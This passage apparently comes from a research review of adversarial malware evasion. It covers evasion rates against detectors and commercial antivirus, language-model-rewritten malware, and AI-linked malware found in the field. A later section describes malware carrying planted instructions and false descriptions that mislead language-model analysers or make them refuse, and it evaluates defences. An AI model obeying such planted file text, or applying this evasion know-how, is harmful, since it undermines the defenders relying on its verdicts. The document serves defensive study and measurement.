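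Digregorio and colleagues checked behaviour more thoroughly than either the Windows or the Linux study. They ran each program in a sandbox five times before altering it and five times after. A program passed if every call that appeared in all the original runs also appeared in at least one of the later runs. This was true in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may have worked too, since normal variation could explain a missing call. But passing doesn't show that the calls came in the same order or that the malware achieved its purpose.

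The success rates are percentages of runs, not of files like the Linux figure, so one program can contribute several successes or failures. They also don't exclude programs that failed the behaviour check, so the 98.6% may include malware that evaded detection but no longer worked.

### One detector, many evasion rates

Even attacks on the same type of detector have very different evasion rates. Hrdonka and Jureček cite earlier studies with rates against MalConv of 8.4%, 11.41%, 32.5%, 97.72% and almost 100%. The 8.4% rate is for Linux files, and the others are for Windows files. The studies also allowed different changes to the files, and MalConv is a design that each research group can train on its own files and use with its own threshold.

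A higher evasion rate may also reflect a more conspicuous attack. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) argues that the evasion rate alone is not enough to judge a method, and also compares how much each method enlarges the files. An attack that adds a few kilobytes is more useful than one that has the same evasion rate but makes the program several times larger.

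## How often does evasion succeed against commercial products and in real attacks?

Each laboratory attack in the previous section had to fool only one model. A commercial security product checks a file in several ways and at several times, so an attacker who fools its machine-learning detector may still fail.

### Why a product is harder to fool than a model

Before a program runs, a product can compare it with signatures of known malware and score it with learned detectors. It can also check the file's reputation with the vendor's servers, including who signed it and how many other computers have it. Those servers may run a suspicious file in a sandbox. If the program starts, the product monitors its behaviour and can stop it. The vendor can also update the product, so it may later block a file it previously allowed.

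*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious installer that posed as a recipe-finding app. It carried what looked like a legitimate digital signature, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. It became suspicious because hardly any other software in the affected organisations had the same signer and because the file's bytes looked almost random. A sandbox then confirmed that it was malware. The installer reached more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

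The evasion rate against one layer is therefore a poor guide to the rate against the whole product. Suppose 90% of altered files get past a static model and 10% get past behaviour monitoring. Between 0% and 10% will get past both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These percentages also don't reflect that behaviour monitoring can act only after a program has started and perhaps done some damage.

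### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Extra layers help less if one model has too much influence on the verdict. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding one list of text strings to malicious files, without rewriting the malware, could make Cylance's antivirus product classify most of them as harmless. The product relied on a neural network that gave too much weight to certain text, including text associated with a particular game.

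Reported success rates for the Cylance bypass differ. Skylight's researchers said the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an entry in a public record of software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% and notes that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The entry concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

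Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and automatically updated its customers' software on 21 July. The update added checks for tampering and removed the features that attackers could change most easily. The CERT Coordination Center expected that similar attacks could still exploit the remaining features, and advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

The quick repair was possible because the researchers published their findings. A criminal who found the same weakness would have had every reason to keep it secret.

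### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

Kaspersky, another security company, built a neural network similar to the one in its product and attacked it. The company's article is undated, but the newest research it cites is from 2021. Kaspersky trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. At a threshold that flagged one in every 100,000 harmless files, the network caught about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

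When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack hid about 89% of the malware the network had caught, which would leave the network catching only about 7% of the collection. Changing only the features that describe a file's text hid 80%.

An attacker who didn't know the network could do about as well by training substitute models, provided they knew how the product computed its features. Kaspersky considers it typical for an attacker to know the features but not the network. Many products compute the features on the customer's computer, where an attacker can study the software, then send the features to the vendor's servers for a verdict.

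Unlike Cylance's model, this one had no single weakness that could be exploited with most files. Adding the same average content to every file hid only 17% of the malware it had detected, and choosing from several such additions hid 25% to 30%.

The 89% is closer to a feature-space result than to a test with real malware. The attack changed the numbers that describe each file, within limits meant to match what someone could add to a working program, and the article doesn't mention running any altered programs. The figure also applies only to the network. Kaspersky's full product also uses behavioural data, cloud statistics, detection rules and human analysts, so the company argues that evading the network wouldn't be enough to evade the product. That's plausible, but the article doesn't report how many altered files evaded the full product.

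### Academic attacks on leading antivirus products

*Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (Kozák and Jureček, 2023) tested ten top-rated antivirus products on VirusTotal. The study used 2,000 malicious Windows files, altered with five academic tools designed to fool two public research models, the EMBER trees and MalConv. If a product still caught a file, a second tool altered it again. Two products from the same company gave identical results, so the study reports nine sets of figures.

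The best pair of tools had an average evasion rate of 15.9%. No pair got more than 3.48% of the files past the hardest product to evade, while the best pair got 44.8% past the easiest.

Success against research models didn't carry over well to commercial products. One tool's developers reported evasion rates of 74.4% against decision trees and 97.7% against MalConv, but on its own the tool got only about 2% of files past the nine products on average. A tool that picked its changes at random did better, at about 12%. A version of this second tool trained to beat the EMBER trees also got only about 2% through, apparently because it had learned to exploit weaknesses that the products didn't share.

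Other studies report much higher rates. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), the best combination of tools evaded antivirus products about 58% of the time on average, ranging from roughly 30% to 78% depending on the product. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites the developers of the MalwareTotal tool, who claim evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products.

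The dataset paper reported less success for attackers, although MalwareTotal was one of the tools it used. In one collection, 98.35% of the files that the 2018 EMBER detector had caught evaded it after being altered, but most of ten leading products still performed well. These results don't refute the higher claims, because the researchers had adapted MalwareTotal and aimed it at research models. They do show that the 2018 detector is an outdated benchmark. It recognised only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in that collection, compared with 97.6% for its 2024 successor, which was also much harder to evade.

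The tests by Kozák and Jureček and in the dataset paper probably make evasion look easier than it is. The products on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the versions customers install, and without cloud-based analysis of behaviour. Neither study checked whether the altered files still worked, so some of the files that evaded detection may have been broken.

### Rewriting malware with a language model

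Those tools mostly alter finished programs, but someone who has a program's source code can ask a language model to rewrite that instead. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this on ten Windows malware programs. Codestral, an open language model, rewrote the programs one function at a time, and a researcher fixed the errors that stopped them from compiling.

This produced 618 variants, of which 449 (73%) triggered fewer antivirus engines on VirusTotal than the original program did. The table shows average results for six of the ten programs. The last column covers only variants that fewer engines flagged.

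| Malware | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the variants | Variants that kept their function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |

Exeinfector is a simple program. For more complex programs, detection typically fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, though it hardly changed for some, such as Conti. If 70 engines scanned Dexter, about 58 would flag the original and about 51 would flag the average variant.

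The study also reports a success rate of up to 91%, but this is the share of one small group of variants that a single learned classifier, MalGraph, failed to detect. MalGraph had detected only four of the ten original programs. Two other classifiers, including MalConv, had detected none, so the variants had no detection to evade.

For those four programs, the researchers report MalGraph's results separately for six kinds of rewriting, which makes 24 combinations. No variant evaded MalGraph in 15 of them, and the average evasion rate across all 24 is about 20%. The 91% is the highest of the 24 results and came from Babuk, a ransomware program that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. On a second scanning service, the share of engines that detected Babuk fell only from 83.7% to an average of 80.0% across its variants. A variant can completely fool one classifier without changing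 this average much, because one engine out of 70 accounts for only 1.4 percentage points.

Many of the variants also stopped working as intended. The researchers compared the requests that each program made to Windows before and after rewriting, and accepted a variant only if it kept almost all of them in the same order. Among variants that were flagged by fewer VirusTotal engines than the original program, 20% to 86% passed this test, depending on the program. The MalGraph figures include variants that failed it.

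The manual repairs took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant, which is little work for someone who knows the programming language and has the source code. The 618 variants aren't independent successes, though, because each new one usually kept the changes made in the one before.

A conventional tool that searches for useful changes to finished programs did about as well as the language model. On average, 72.2% of VirusTotal's engines flagged the language model's variants of Dexter, and 78.2% flagged the conventional tool's version. For Fungus, the figures were 63.2% for the language model and 61.6% for the conventional tool. Codestral is far weaker than current models, which would probably break fewer programs and need fewer repairs. Rewriting would then take less work, but each variant wouldn't necessarily be harder to detect.

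### What AI does in malware found in the field

Criminals and government hackers already use language models in malware, but often for purposes other than evasion. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described five malware families with new AI features.

| Malware | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A language model rewrites the malware's code | Experimental |
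| PROMPTLOCK | A language model writes scripts that steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A language model writes commands that collect documents | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's computer search for secrets | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | The code contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Used in attacks |

Only PROMPTFLUX used a model to disguise its own code. One version was meant to rewrite itself every hour, but some of PROMPTFLUX's features were unfinished, and Google found that it couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL in a real campaign against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model during a live operation.

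By May 2026, attackers were also using AI to disguise malware in real operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had padded both with harmless-looking code that served no purpose. One program contained 32 separate checks of whether daylight saving time was in force. The disguise was imperfect, since comments in the other program marked which parts were unused. Google doesn't report how often the padding worked.

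In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a shift towards autonomous attacks in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*. Greater autonomy can make an attack faster without making its individual steps harder to detect.

### Twelve files out of 405

Unit 42 looked for AI-linked malware in the records that Palo Alto Networks' products send back from customers' computers. It started with 405 files whose code, delivery or branding involved AI. Only 12 appeared on protected computers, and all 12 triggered alerts. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. Unit 42 concluded that "the AI component does not evade detection."

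The study is good evidence that public collections make AI-linked malware look more widely used than it is. It is much weaker evidence about evasion, partly because few of the 12 files were relevant to that question. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was partly written by a language model. Another was included only because it arrived with AI-themed bait.

A vendor can also count only the malware that it or someone else has recognised. Unit 42 searched its records for the 405 files by their hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's exact contents, and found none that had reached a computer without triggering an alert. But changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so the search would have missed any copy that a language model had rewritten for one victim. It would also have missed malware that nobody had identified yet.

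Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. They end before most of the AI-assisted attacks that Google described, and include no malware written with 2026 models.

The figure of 12 out of 405 counts each distinct file once, no matter how many computers it reached, and the fake recipe app alone accounted for more than 9,600 alerts. The figure therefore doesn't measure harm, and it isn't an evasion rate either.

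### A script with no known signature

On 3 June 2026, according to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, an attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. A search by hash can't find this kind of script. Huntress, a security company, is confident that a language model wrote it. The script's title described it as fully fixed, it still contained a made-up server name from the model's template, and it produced a neatly formatted report of what it had collected.

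Attackers usually do this job with well-known tools that security products recognise immediately. This script was new and probably unique, so no product could have had a signature for it. But its behaviour was conspicuous, because it tried five ways of finding the network's central server and made no effort to hide what it was doing. Huntress recovered the full text from the server's logs.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) concludes that such one-off scripts make signature-based antivirus ineffective. That is reasonable for signatures that match exact files or text, but Huntress doesn't report scanning the script with any antivirus product, so the case doesn't show that the script would have evaded a complete one. The case also doesn't show that behavioural detection stopped the attack in time. About half an hour after running the script, the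 attacker started a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data, and Huntress' account suggests that the theft succeeded.

Unit 42 and Huntress largely agree that malware has to behave in much the same way whoever writes it. Both companies sell products that monitor behaviour, so they benefit from that conclusion, but it also fits the earlier finding that behavioural features worked better than static ones on new malware families. Unit 42's general statement that AI doesn't evade detection goes too far, because AI makes it easy to produce files that no signature matches. An organisation that relies mainly on signatures is more exposed to such files than one with several layers of defence.

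### More attempts for less money

AI may do more to make attacks quick and cheap than to make each one harder to detect. Huntress found that the June intruder followed a familiar pattern, and believes that AI lets criminals carry out such attacks faster. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Some keep their costs down by automatically opening trial accounts with AI services and switching between them. The Huntress and Google reports are more recent than Unit 42's data from customers' computers.

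When variants take less time or money to produce, attackers can try more of them, which can help even if the evasion rate stays the same. If each new variant has an independent 2% chance of getting past a product, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% with 50 attempts and about 98% with 200.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but variants of the same program share behaviour, so a product that stops one will often stop the rest. Each blocked attempt may also alert the defenders and give the vendor a new sample to learn from. An attacker who can test variants privately before using them avoids both risks, so how easily outsiders can obtain a product's verdicts matters to defenders.

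## Can malware mislead a language model that reads it?

Security companies use language models too. The models read material extracted from a suspicious file and return a summary or a verdict, often when faster checks can't determine whether the file is malicious. This gives attackers a new way to evade detection, because they can add text to the file that is meant to mislead the model.

### What the model receives

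Because a whole program is often too long for a model, other software extracts the file's headers, the names of imported functions and any readable text. A decompiler can also turn the machine code into an approximation of the source code. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) gave models this decompiled code and asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether it was malware. Commercial tools often explain the file as well. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites VirusTotal's Code Insight and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender as examples.

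Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft announced in August 2025, lets a language model direct the analysis itself. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the process:

1. Standard tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining.
2. Other tools map the paths the program can take when it runs.
3. The model calls further tools to examine important functions, and logs each finding so that people can check it later.
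4. A validator can compare the claims in the report with this log, drawing on statements from human experts.
5. The system classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

In one test, the model mistook a function for a trick to hinder analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

### How often the verdicts are right

Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious files that a system flags, so a recall of 83% means a false-negative rate of 17%. Microsoft tested Project Ire on Windows drivers, which are programs that work closely with the operating system, and on nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify.

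| Test files | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Files other tools couldn't classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

A recall of 26% is low, but human analysts would otherwise have had to find all of the malware. The precision of 89% depends on the share of test files that were malicious, which the figures imply was slightly more than half. If only 1 in 100 files had been malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 6%.

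Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that Project Ire had contradicted a human expert in several cases and been right.

*MARS* (Choi, 2026), by the lead researcher on *ALIBI*, is a larger and newer comparison. It tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The models saw extracted text and other data but no decompiled code. The table counts a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

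| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged, out of 597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.8% | 93.1% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.1% | 3 |
| Gemma4-31B | 98.6% | 81.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5% | 79.1% | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.5% | 77.4% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 97.2% | 65 |

The files in this collection were easier to classify than the difficult ones on which Project Ire scored much lower. A simple classifier given only each file's processor type, size, entropy, packing and signature status did about as well as the language models. Its balanced accuracy was 93.6% on Windows files and 88.8% on Linux files, while the language models averaged 92.4% and 90.9%. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on files from the same collection.

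The language models also used other evidence. On the 300 files where the simple classifier was least certain, it was right 71.0% of the time, while the language models were right 84.0% to 94.0% of the time. Some of that evidence may have been familiar product or publisher names, so the result doesn't show that the models understood what the programs do.

The same model can also give different verdicts on the same file. Choi ran Gemini ten times on each of 30 Windows files, and its decision on whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for only 21 of them.

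More capable models also seem to rely heavily on names. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on reverse engineering. Removing the names of functions and variables from a program made the tasks considerably harder, while changing how the program was compiled hardly mattered. Spence and colleagues suggest that agents rely more on words, which in malware the attacker chooses, than on the machine instructions themselves.

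### When text in a file becomes an instruction

When an analyst asks a model what a file does, the software joins the question and the file's contents into one text. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it as if the analyst had written it, a problem called indirect prompt injection.

A planted instruction is meant to change the task a language model performs, whereas innocent words added to spam change the evidence a filter uses. Like other content that never runs, the instruction is easy to add without breaking the malware.

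The security research group Cisco Talos tracked four families of real malware containing text meant to influence AI analysis, with 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026 (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*). The earliest was FRUITSHELL, which has a comment that falsely describes it as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers.

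Attackers evidently thought the comment was worth copying, but that doesn't show it worked. In Talos's tests, even the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs, and that figure isn't an evasion rate for complete security products. The 84 samples also don't show how common the practice is, because Talos selected only samples that contained such text.

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a technique in which malware includes a comment meant to make a language model refuse to analyse the file.

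How well planted instructions work depends on the model and on how the system uses it. Choi also tested a design in which the model only lists a file's suspicious or reassuring features and a fixed formula turns the list into a verdict. After Choi added instruction-like text to the extracted data, this system missed 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously caught with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5 of 75 with Gemma, and none of 64 with GLM. The formula couldn't prevent these misses because the model still supplied its inputs. When the same three models gave verdicts directly, planted instructions caused no clear fall in their combined recall.

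### Planted text can give malware away

Text can influence a model only if the model can read it. Packing hides code from a static detector, but it would also hide an instruction from the model. Fetterman therefore argues that defenders can always detect text meant to influence a model and use it as evidence. An honest programmer has little reason to tell an AI analyst that a file needs no analysis, and Talos searches for this kind of language to find new malware.

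Detecting planted text is less certain than Fetterman suggests. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites an earlier study that found ways past two kinds of filter for such text, one using fixed patterns and the other a neural network. Harmless AI applications can also contain instructions for language models, so a filter that flagged all such text would raise false alarms.

A false description may be harder to spot than a command, because legitimate programs are full of descriptions. Choi and colleagues compared the two on 35 malicious Windows files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified correctly. Embedded commands didn't make the model call any of them harmless, but a plausible false account of each program's purpose misled it about 30.

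GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 files harmless after the same change, but GPT gave 25 of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. The change may not have caused all of these milder verdicts, because the researchers had selected files that Gemini judged malicious beforehand, without using GPT's or Claude's verdicts. A milder verdict could still help an attacker by putting the file lower in an analyst's queue.

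The false description has to fit the program to be convincing. On 40 malicious Linux files, where it was less convincing, Gemini classified 16 as harmless. Choi and colleagues left the programs' code unchanged but didn't run the altered files to confirm that they still worked.

### Treating file contents as evidence

Fetterman's main rule is to treat text inside a file as evidence, never as an instruction. Santos-Grueiro tested ways of enforcing this rule in 40 cases, using two language models and 20 purpose-built programs. Each program contained text meant to make the model propose an unsafe action.

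| Protection | Unsafe proposals | Unsafe actions authorised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 40 | Not tested |
| File contents presented only as data | 15 of 40 | Not tested |
| Same presentation, plus a permission check outside the model | 15 of 40 | 0 |

Presenting the contents as data helped, but the model could still treat them as instructions. The permission check compared each proposed action with what the analyst had authorised, so it didn't depend on the model's judgement. It allowed all 40 legitimate requests. Such a check can stop a harmful action, but the model may still return a false verdict.

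Warning the model about false claims gives only partial protection. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that the attacker controlled a file's text and that it should verify any claims in it. The number of malicious files Gemini classified as harmless fell from 29 of 35 to 15.

They recommend that other software verify the claims before the model sees them. For example, if text in a file names a well-known company as the file's maker, the software can check the digital signature and tell the model whether the claim is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. They didn't test this defence, and it is limited because malware such as Stuxnet has carried valid signatures.

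### When the model gives no verdict

If a system treats every file without a malware warning as clean, an attacker can succeed just by stopping the analysis. The system should therefore treat a refusal, a timeout or an unusable answer as a failed analysis, and it can keep the file blocked until another detector or a person has examined it.

Models can also fail without any attack. In the *MARS* tests, none of the six models gave a verdict on 11 malicious files because the software had extracted too much data for them to handle. Choi counted failures on malicious files as misses, so they lower the recall figures.

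This rule creates extra work. Qwen gave no usable verdict on 41 of the 1,195 files when asked directly. At that rate, a service checking 100,000 files a day would have about 3,400 without a usable verdict, and attackers could increase that number by submitting files designed to cause refusals.

An incomplete analysis can also be mistaken for a finished one. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a warning that a poorly designed system may classify a file before reaching the malicious part.

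### Keeping independent checks

A check that doesn't interpret language can't follow a planted instruction. The fixed rules that Choi used for comparison gave the same verdicts with and without the instruction. But they caught only 152 of 300 malicious Windows files and none of 298 malicious Linux files.

A sandbox can record what a program does even if the program's comments are misleading. But the log may include text that the program wrote or sent, which the attacker controls, so a language model that reads the log may encounter the same kind of planted instruction.

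The false descriptions that Choi and colleagues added to mislead language models also caused Windows Defender to miss 10 of the 39 files it had caught before. The added text and altered file details apparently disrupted the patterns Defender looks for, even though it doesn't interpret the descriptions.

Several analysis tools can also repeat the same false claim. Santos-Grueiro used three tools on 16 further programs and had two models write reports from their combined output. A rule that counted each record as separate support accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. When the system grouped records from the same source in the program, it rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 supported ones. This works only if the system has recorded where each piece of information came from, and grouping can't prove that the remaining sources are independent.

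## How should a detector's robustness be measured?

Malware is rare on most computers, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the files it flags. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. That produces 950 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 49% of the alarms are right. If attackers then alter half of the detected malware so that it passes, 475 true alarms remain alongside the same 999 false ones, and the share falls to 32%.

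### A fixed, low false-positive rate

Many test collections hide this problem because half of their files are malicious. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) plans to repeat its main tests with more realistic mixtures, including one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, a ratio earlier researchers considered close to what companies see on their computers. If a detector catches 95% of malware with a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of its alarms are correct on a half-malicious collection, but only 63% are correct at the 1:55 ratio. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% makes about 95% of alarms correct at that ratio.

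The F1 score also depends on the share of malware in the test set. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested MaMaDroid, an Android malware detector, after training it on a dataset that was 90% malware. Its F1 score was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. A detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.18 and 0.95.

Detection and false-positive rates don't depend on the proportion of malware in the test set, since the first is calculated only from malicious files and the second only from harmless ones. Researchers should therefore report what share of malware a detector catches, before and after an attack, at a fixed low false-positive rate. Readers can then estimate how many true and false alarms to expect from their own mixture of files. Fixing the rate also stops a detector from looking robust just because it flags almost everything.

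*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against setting the threshold on the test data. Developers can instead set it on separate, older files and report the false-positive rate it produces on the test data.

Even at the same false-positive rate, two detectors' evasion rates may not be comparable if the detectors caught different files before the attack. Suppose one detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and loses 90 of them to an attack, an evasion rate of 10%. Another catches only the 100 most obvious files and loses 5, a rate of 5%. The second looks more robust, but after the attack it catches only 95 files, compared with 810 for the first. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, therefore attacked only files that all nine versions of their Windows detector had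 caught. This made the comparison fair, but at a 0.5% false-positive rate, only 54 malicious files from September 2024 qualified.

### Testing on newer files

A detector in use has to judge files that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Many researchers test detectors by splitting one collection at random into training and test files, so some training files are newer than the test files. Malware comes in families, and a detector trained on one member can often recognise the others. A random split probably puts relatives of most test files in the training set, but in real use some families will be new.

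Pendlebury and colleagues measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. With the years mixed at random, the DREBIN detector had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained both on 2014 and tested them on the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
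- Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use.

They also proposed a summary measure called area under time (AUT), which averages a score f over n successive periods:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

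Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. The formula doesn't weight months by number of files, so a month with very few files can distort the result. Ponte and colleagues give a similar warning in *EXE-Bench*.

Time-ordered testing also changed which detector looked best. Of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but a neural network that used DREBIN's features came first in their time-ordered test, with 0.64. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps and tested on four later years instead of two. This time DREBIN did better than the neural network, falling from 0.85 to 0.47 while the neural network fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The later study also used fewer features, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the different result.

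These Android results are old, and the decline isn't always so steep. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a detector based on EMBER fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

### Labels copied from antivirus engines

Most collections take their labels from antivirus engines, but they use different rules. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless only if no engine flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of their source. Excluding these apps makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases. *MH-1M* (2025) notes that some engines flag files much more readily than others, so the number of flags required partly determines what counts as malware.

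No voting rule can identify malware that every engine misses. *AndroTruth* (2025) took its labels from experts' technical reports, and its malware included some Gigabud samples that no engine had flagged. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 files labeled harmless in a test are such malware. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 10 files that really are harmless will have a reported false-positive rate of 0.3%. One that flags the same 10 files but misses all 20 malware samples will have a rate of 0.1%, so the worse detector looks better. Engines also wrongly flag some harmless files, such as packed programs.

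Attackers may be able to manipulate the labels used to train and test malware detectors. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that anyone can submit files to VirusTotal, and that people who build training collections may later copy its verdicts. An attacker who gets antivirus engines to mislabel specially made files could therefore corrupt detectors trained on those files. If the test files carry the same false labels, the test will count the detector's learned errors as correct.

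### Altered files that no longer work

Counting broken malware as successful evasion makes a detector look weaker than it is. Scano and colleagues ran their behaviour test on a real phone, using apps altered by earlier attacks. All the apps they took from one attack installed, but only 8 of the 50 they ran behaved like the originals. For a second attack, AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 did.

AdvDroidZero got 84% of altered apps past DREBIN, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% both evaded detection and still worked. They multiplied the evasion rate by the average share of apps that still worked, which assumes that apps that evade detection work as often as the rest. Their test of whether an app works may also be too strict, since an app fails if any monitored function call from the original run is missing, even if calls normally vary between runs.

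A robustness test should also report how many times the attacker could query the detector, because this affects the evasion rate. AdvDroidZero got 10% of newer apps past DREBIN when it could query the detector 10 times per app, and 31% when it could query it 40 times.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

A detector can also look more robust than it is if the test uses an attack designed for something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works. The attacker is limited only by the knowledge and abilities that the test allows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, because researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defences. For example, a defence may distort the gradients that an attack follows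 without removing the inputs that would fool the detector.

Trying an adaptive attack isn't always enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so they concluded that this kind of test can't be automated, which means someone has to work out how each defence might fail.

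Malware defences have had similar problems. Adaptive attacks have broken function-call features that many leading defences relied on, according to He and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained one version of their detector to resist small changes to its input values. Changes of that size evaded it 2% to 5% of the time on average, but changes four times as large evaded it about 70% of the time. Versions trained on rewritten programs gave no protection against either size of change.

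A low success rate may also mean that the attack isn't working properly. The program-rewriting attack that Li and colleagues used evaded their undefended detector only 13% of the time. They therefore tried it on MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time, in line with the results of the attack's developers.

When researchers try several attacks, they should count a file as evading the detector if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 files past a detector. If they succeed on different files, an attacker who tries both will get 60 files past it, but the evasion rate reported for either attack alone would be 30%.

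In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a layered detector with signatures, static analysis and behavioural analysis, and tested it as a whole. Attackers who knew more about the whole system evaded it more often and exposed weaknesses that tests of the separate parts had missed.

### Android defences under a stronger attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested several defences with an attack designed for yes-or-no features. Their detectors recorded whether an Android app had each of 10,000 features, such as a particular permission. A gradient-based attack may propose a value of 0.4 for a feature, and simply rounding this to 0 can undo the attack. The new method tries to change as few features as possible, making the most promising changes first,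 one at a time, and stopping when the app evades detection.

Some defences add a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. An adaptive attack on an app with features x′ then has to meet two conditions, where f is the malware detector, g the tampering score and τ its threshold:

f(x′) = harmless and g(x′) ≤ τ

An attacker who ignores the second detector tries to meet only the first condition. The table shows how often the new attack succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the malware detector. PAD-SMA combines a second detector with training on altered examples, AT-MaxMA uses only that training, and DNN+ and KDE use only a second detector.

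| Defence | Second detector ignored | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, no limit | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.75% | 100% | 3.13% |
| KDE | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DNN+ | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 6.22% |
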